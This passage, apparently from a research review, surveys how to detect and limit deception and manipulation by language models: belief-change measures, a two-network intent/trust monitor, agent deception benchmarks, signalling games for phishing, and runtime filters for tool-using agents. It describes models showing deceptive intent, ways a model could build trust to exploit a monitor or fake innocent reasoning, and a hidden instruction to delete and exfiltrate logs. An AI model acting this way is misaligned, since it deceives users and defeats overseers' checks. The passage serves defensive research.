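The listener's beliefs are harder to obtain. In Abdulhai and colleagues' work, the listener was another language model, and the human raters judged how deceptive the conversations looked. The correlation of 0.79 therefore doesn't show that the measure tracks what a human listener would believe.

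In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 participants discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it or getting them to spend money. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation did not correlate with how far participants' beliefs moved.

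Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently predicted too much change and others too little. Even a correlation of 0.5 is weak for a safety monitor. If actual and predicted changes both follow bell curves, a monitor that flagged the 10% of conversations with the largest predicted changes would catch only about a third of the 10% with the largest actual changes.

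A chatbot could ask its users what they believe after every message, but this would be tiresome and might change their answers. Watching for harmful actions is easier. In *From Trust to Compromise*, Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues count a simulated phishing attack as successful only if the simulated victim then completes an action outside the chat. Software can verify such an action, but by then the harm may already have happened.

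A designer also has to decide whether to count any attempt to manipulate as a failure, or only a harmful result. Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues count the attempt as a harm in itself, because it bypasses the person's reasoning, and they measure attempts and effects separately. A filter can block attempts by examining the text, but to prevent harmful beliefs it needs an estimate of what the person thinks.

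### Estimating intent and trust together

*OpenDeception* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a monitor that tracks both sides of a conversation. A network called IntentNet uses the AI system's reasoning to assess whether it intends to deceive, and a second network, TrustNet, uses the person's replies to estimate how susceptible they are. The monitor issues a warning when the two assessments together suggest danger.

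Real conversations of this kind are rare and sensitive, so Wu and colleagues generated training data by giving language models roles and goals. Because human annotators often disagreed when scoring a person's trust, TrustNet learned from pairs of replies, one more trusting than the other. On validation data, IntentNet was right more than 93% of the time. TrustNet identified the more trusting reply 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

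Wu and colleagues tested 11 language models and three reasoning models in 50 scenarios based on real deception cases. Most models showed deceptive intent in more than 90% of their conversations, and larger models showed it more often. The models were pursuing goals in scenarios chosen for their risk of deception, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant deceives people. A model's success at deceiving also depended strongly on how well it followed instructions.

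In a case study adapted from a real conversation in which a chatbot encouraged someone towards suicide, the system gave a warning before the person's estimated trust reached a critical level. One case can't show how often such warnings would come in time, or how many would be false. False alarms could be a problem if IntentNet were used alone. If one conversation in 100 were deceptive and IntentNet classified 93% of both deceptive and honest conversations correctly, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Requiring high trust as well should remove some false alarms, but others would probably remain because people also trust honest advisers.

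IntentNet also needs access to the model's reasoning, which outside monitors often don't have. A model trained to avoid setting off IntentNet's alarms might learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to mislead people.

### Lessons from detecting deceivers

#### Compare results with what an honest adviser would achieve

In the ultimatum game, each of the deceiver's offers was plausible by itself, and the anomaly checks worked by examining the pattern of offers and the receiver's total reward. There is now good evidence that checking only the messages is not enough in conversation either. Shen and colleagues' result supports this, and Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative cues in a conversation did not consistently predict whether the person's beliefs or behaviour changed.

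Checking people's outcomes is the obvious addition, but the case for it is still largely inferred from the robot and game results. Suppose that 20% of customers would buy a sponsor's product if they had honest advice. We can learn almost nothing about a chatbot from one purchase it recommended. But if 35 of 100 customers buy the product, that is nearly four standard deviations above the expected 20, which would justify an investigation. It wouldn't prove manipulation, because the product might have become cheaper.

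Two simulated tests of AI agents use parts of this approach, though neither measures effects on human users. In *LH-DECEPTION*, presented at ICLR 2026, one agent carries out a long series of linked tasks for a supervisor whose trust rises and falls, and a separate auditor then reviews the whole series. Across 11 leading models, deception increased under pressure and reduced the supervisor's trust. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives agents matched tasks with and without pressure, which provides the baseline an outcome check needs. It compares each claim an agent makes with the true state of the system at that time, then tracks whether the agent later corrects the claim.

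#### Expect the monitor itself to be a target

*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) combines a model of deceptive communication with data from an online experiment. It describes how a sender can build trust with truthful signals and exploit that trust later. A language model could use the same strategy on a monitor.

Suppose a monitor begins with even odds that a model is manipulative, and each harmless message is 1.5 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a manipulative one. After ten harmless messages, the probability of manipulation is below 2%. A message that is 20 times as likely to come from a manipulative model then raises it to only 26%. If the monitor never let the probability fall below 5%, the same message would raise it to 51%.

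The experiment with the neural predictor at the Waymo junction showed that an adversary can steer a robot's learner with small, plausible movements. The corresponding test for conversation would train a language model against a monitor that updates its belief, then measure how much deception the monitor misses. None of the conversation studies above ran that test.

#### Keep a response for behaviour that fits no known type

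A chatbot that stops answering may leave someone in a crisis without help, or leave a customer believing the last thing it claimed. Better responses might include showing sourced facts without the model's wording, delaying a purchase or bringing in a human adviser. Pandya and colleagues' results support using a recovery policy in driving, but nobody has shown that these chatbot responses correct a false belief. The response also has to cause little disruption when the alarm is false. A short delay before a large payment may be acceptable, but ending every unusual conversation would be too disruptive.

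### When people notice only some of the warning signs

*LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) is more theoretical and builds on the signalling games used earlier for merging cars. A sender chooses how to steer a language model, for example through its prompt. The model then writes a partly random message, and the receiver decides whether to trust it. The receiver's type is their *awareness*, the set of features they notice. Someone who never checks a sender's address has what Zhu calls systematic blindness to that clue. Zhu's earlier *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) gave both the sender and the receiver prompts that shaped their reasoning, and applied this setup to targeted phishing.

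In the newer game, the receiver adds up a score for the features they notice. Zhu approximates these scores with bell curves, so the receiver can compare how likely a score is for an honest message and for a deceptive one. To illustrate the effect of blindness, suppose that phishing emails differ from honest ones in four independent features, each by one standard deviation, and that half of all emails are phishing. Someone who notices all four features misjudges 16% of emails, while someone who notices only one misjudges 31%. If the sender makes that one feature look honest, the person who relies on it can do no better than guess, but the person who notices all four still misjudges only 19%.

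Zhu considers three ways to improve the outcome: making receivers more aware, penalizing deceptive prompts and changing the mix of receivers. The aim is a *benign pooling equilibrium*, in which would-be deceivers do best by sending the same harmless messages as everyone else. Penalizing deceptive prompts has a similar purpose to penalizing exaggeration by merging drivers. In Zhu's numerical experiments, greater awareness and guardrail penalties both reduced successful phishing.

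Unlike the conversational safety game, this game has a list of types with definite limits, but those limits apply to what people notice, not to what they might do. The evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show whether real people's awareness is as stable as the model assumes. A receiver who judges messages by their features also can't detect a false price written exactly like a true one without checking the price itself.

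### Is dialogue too open-ended for guarantees?

The case against guarantees is strong because language can mean almost anything in some context, people's responses have no known limits, some harms appear months later, and people adapt to the systems they use. A simulator that captured all this would have to predict changes in people's beliefs far better than current models do.

One approach is to guarantee much less. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces an AI agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts. In the paper's file-system test, these record whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write files, has confirmation for the change and has already issued a destructive command. A filter then decides which commands to allow in each situation, without trying to interpret the conversation.

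Baheri and Wei estimate from logs what each command does, then calculate the highest risk consistent with the data. If the logs contain too few examples of a command, their filter assumes the worst outcome that engineers have listed as possible. It can therefore block a dangerous command even if the logs contain no accidents. The resulting limit on risk applies to any language model that the filter controls, so engineers can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

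Researchers tested one filter with a scripted agent and six setups using Qwen2.5 language models, for 150 episodes each. Some episodes included a hidden instruction to delete logs and send them out. Without the filter, the rate of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes were unsafe, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence. One model's success rate also rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the filter blocked a premature command and asked again, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

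This is a real guarantee for an agent that uses language, so open-ended text doesn't rule guarantees out. It depends, however, on the chosen facts capturing everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei allow for small departures from this assumption by adding to the certified risk, by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,\eta$$

*T* is the number of steps, and η measures how much the hidden history can change the probabilities of the next outcome. If earlier parts of a conversation could raise the chance that someone accepts a claim from 50% to 60%, η would be at least 0.2, because the chances of accepting and rejecting each change by 0.1. Over ten steps the allowance could reach 1, and the certificate would then guarantee only that the risk is at most 100%, which is always true.

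The method also assumes that the environment responds to a command the same way no matter which model issues it. That is reasonable for a file system but not for a person, since a more persuasive model will get more agreement. In the test, requests for confirmation succeeded half the time, whatever the agent wrote. If a real person gave the confirmation, a model could mislead them into approving a harmful change, and the filter would then allow it.

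A designer could reduce that risk by having the software ask for confirmation outside the conversation. Before a deletion, the software could show the person the exact files, read directly from the disk, and state that nobody can recover them. The person would then have accurate information about the command, even if the model had misled them about why they needed to run it.
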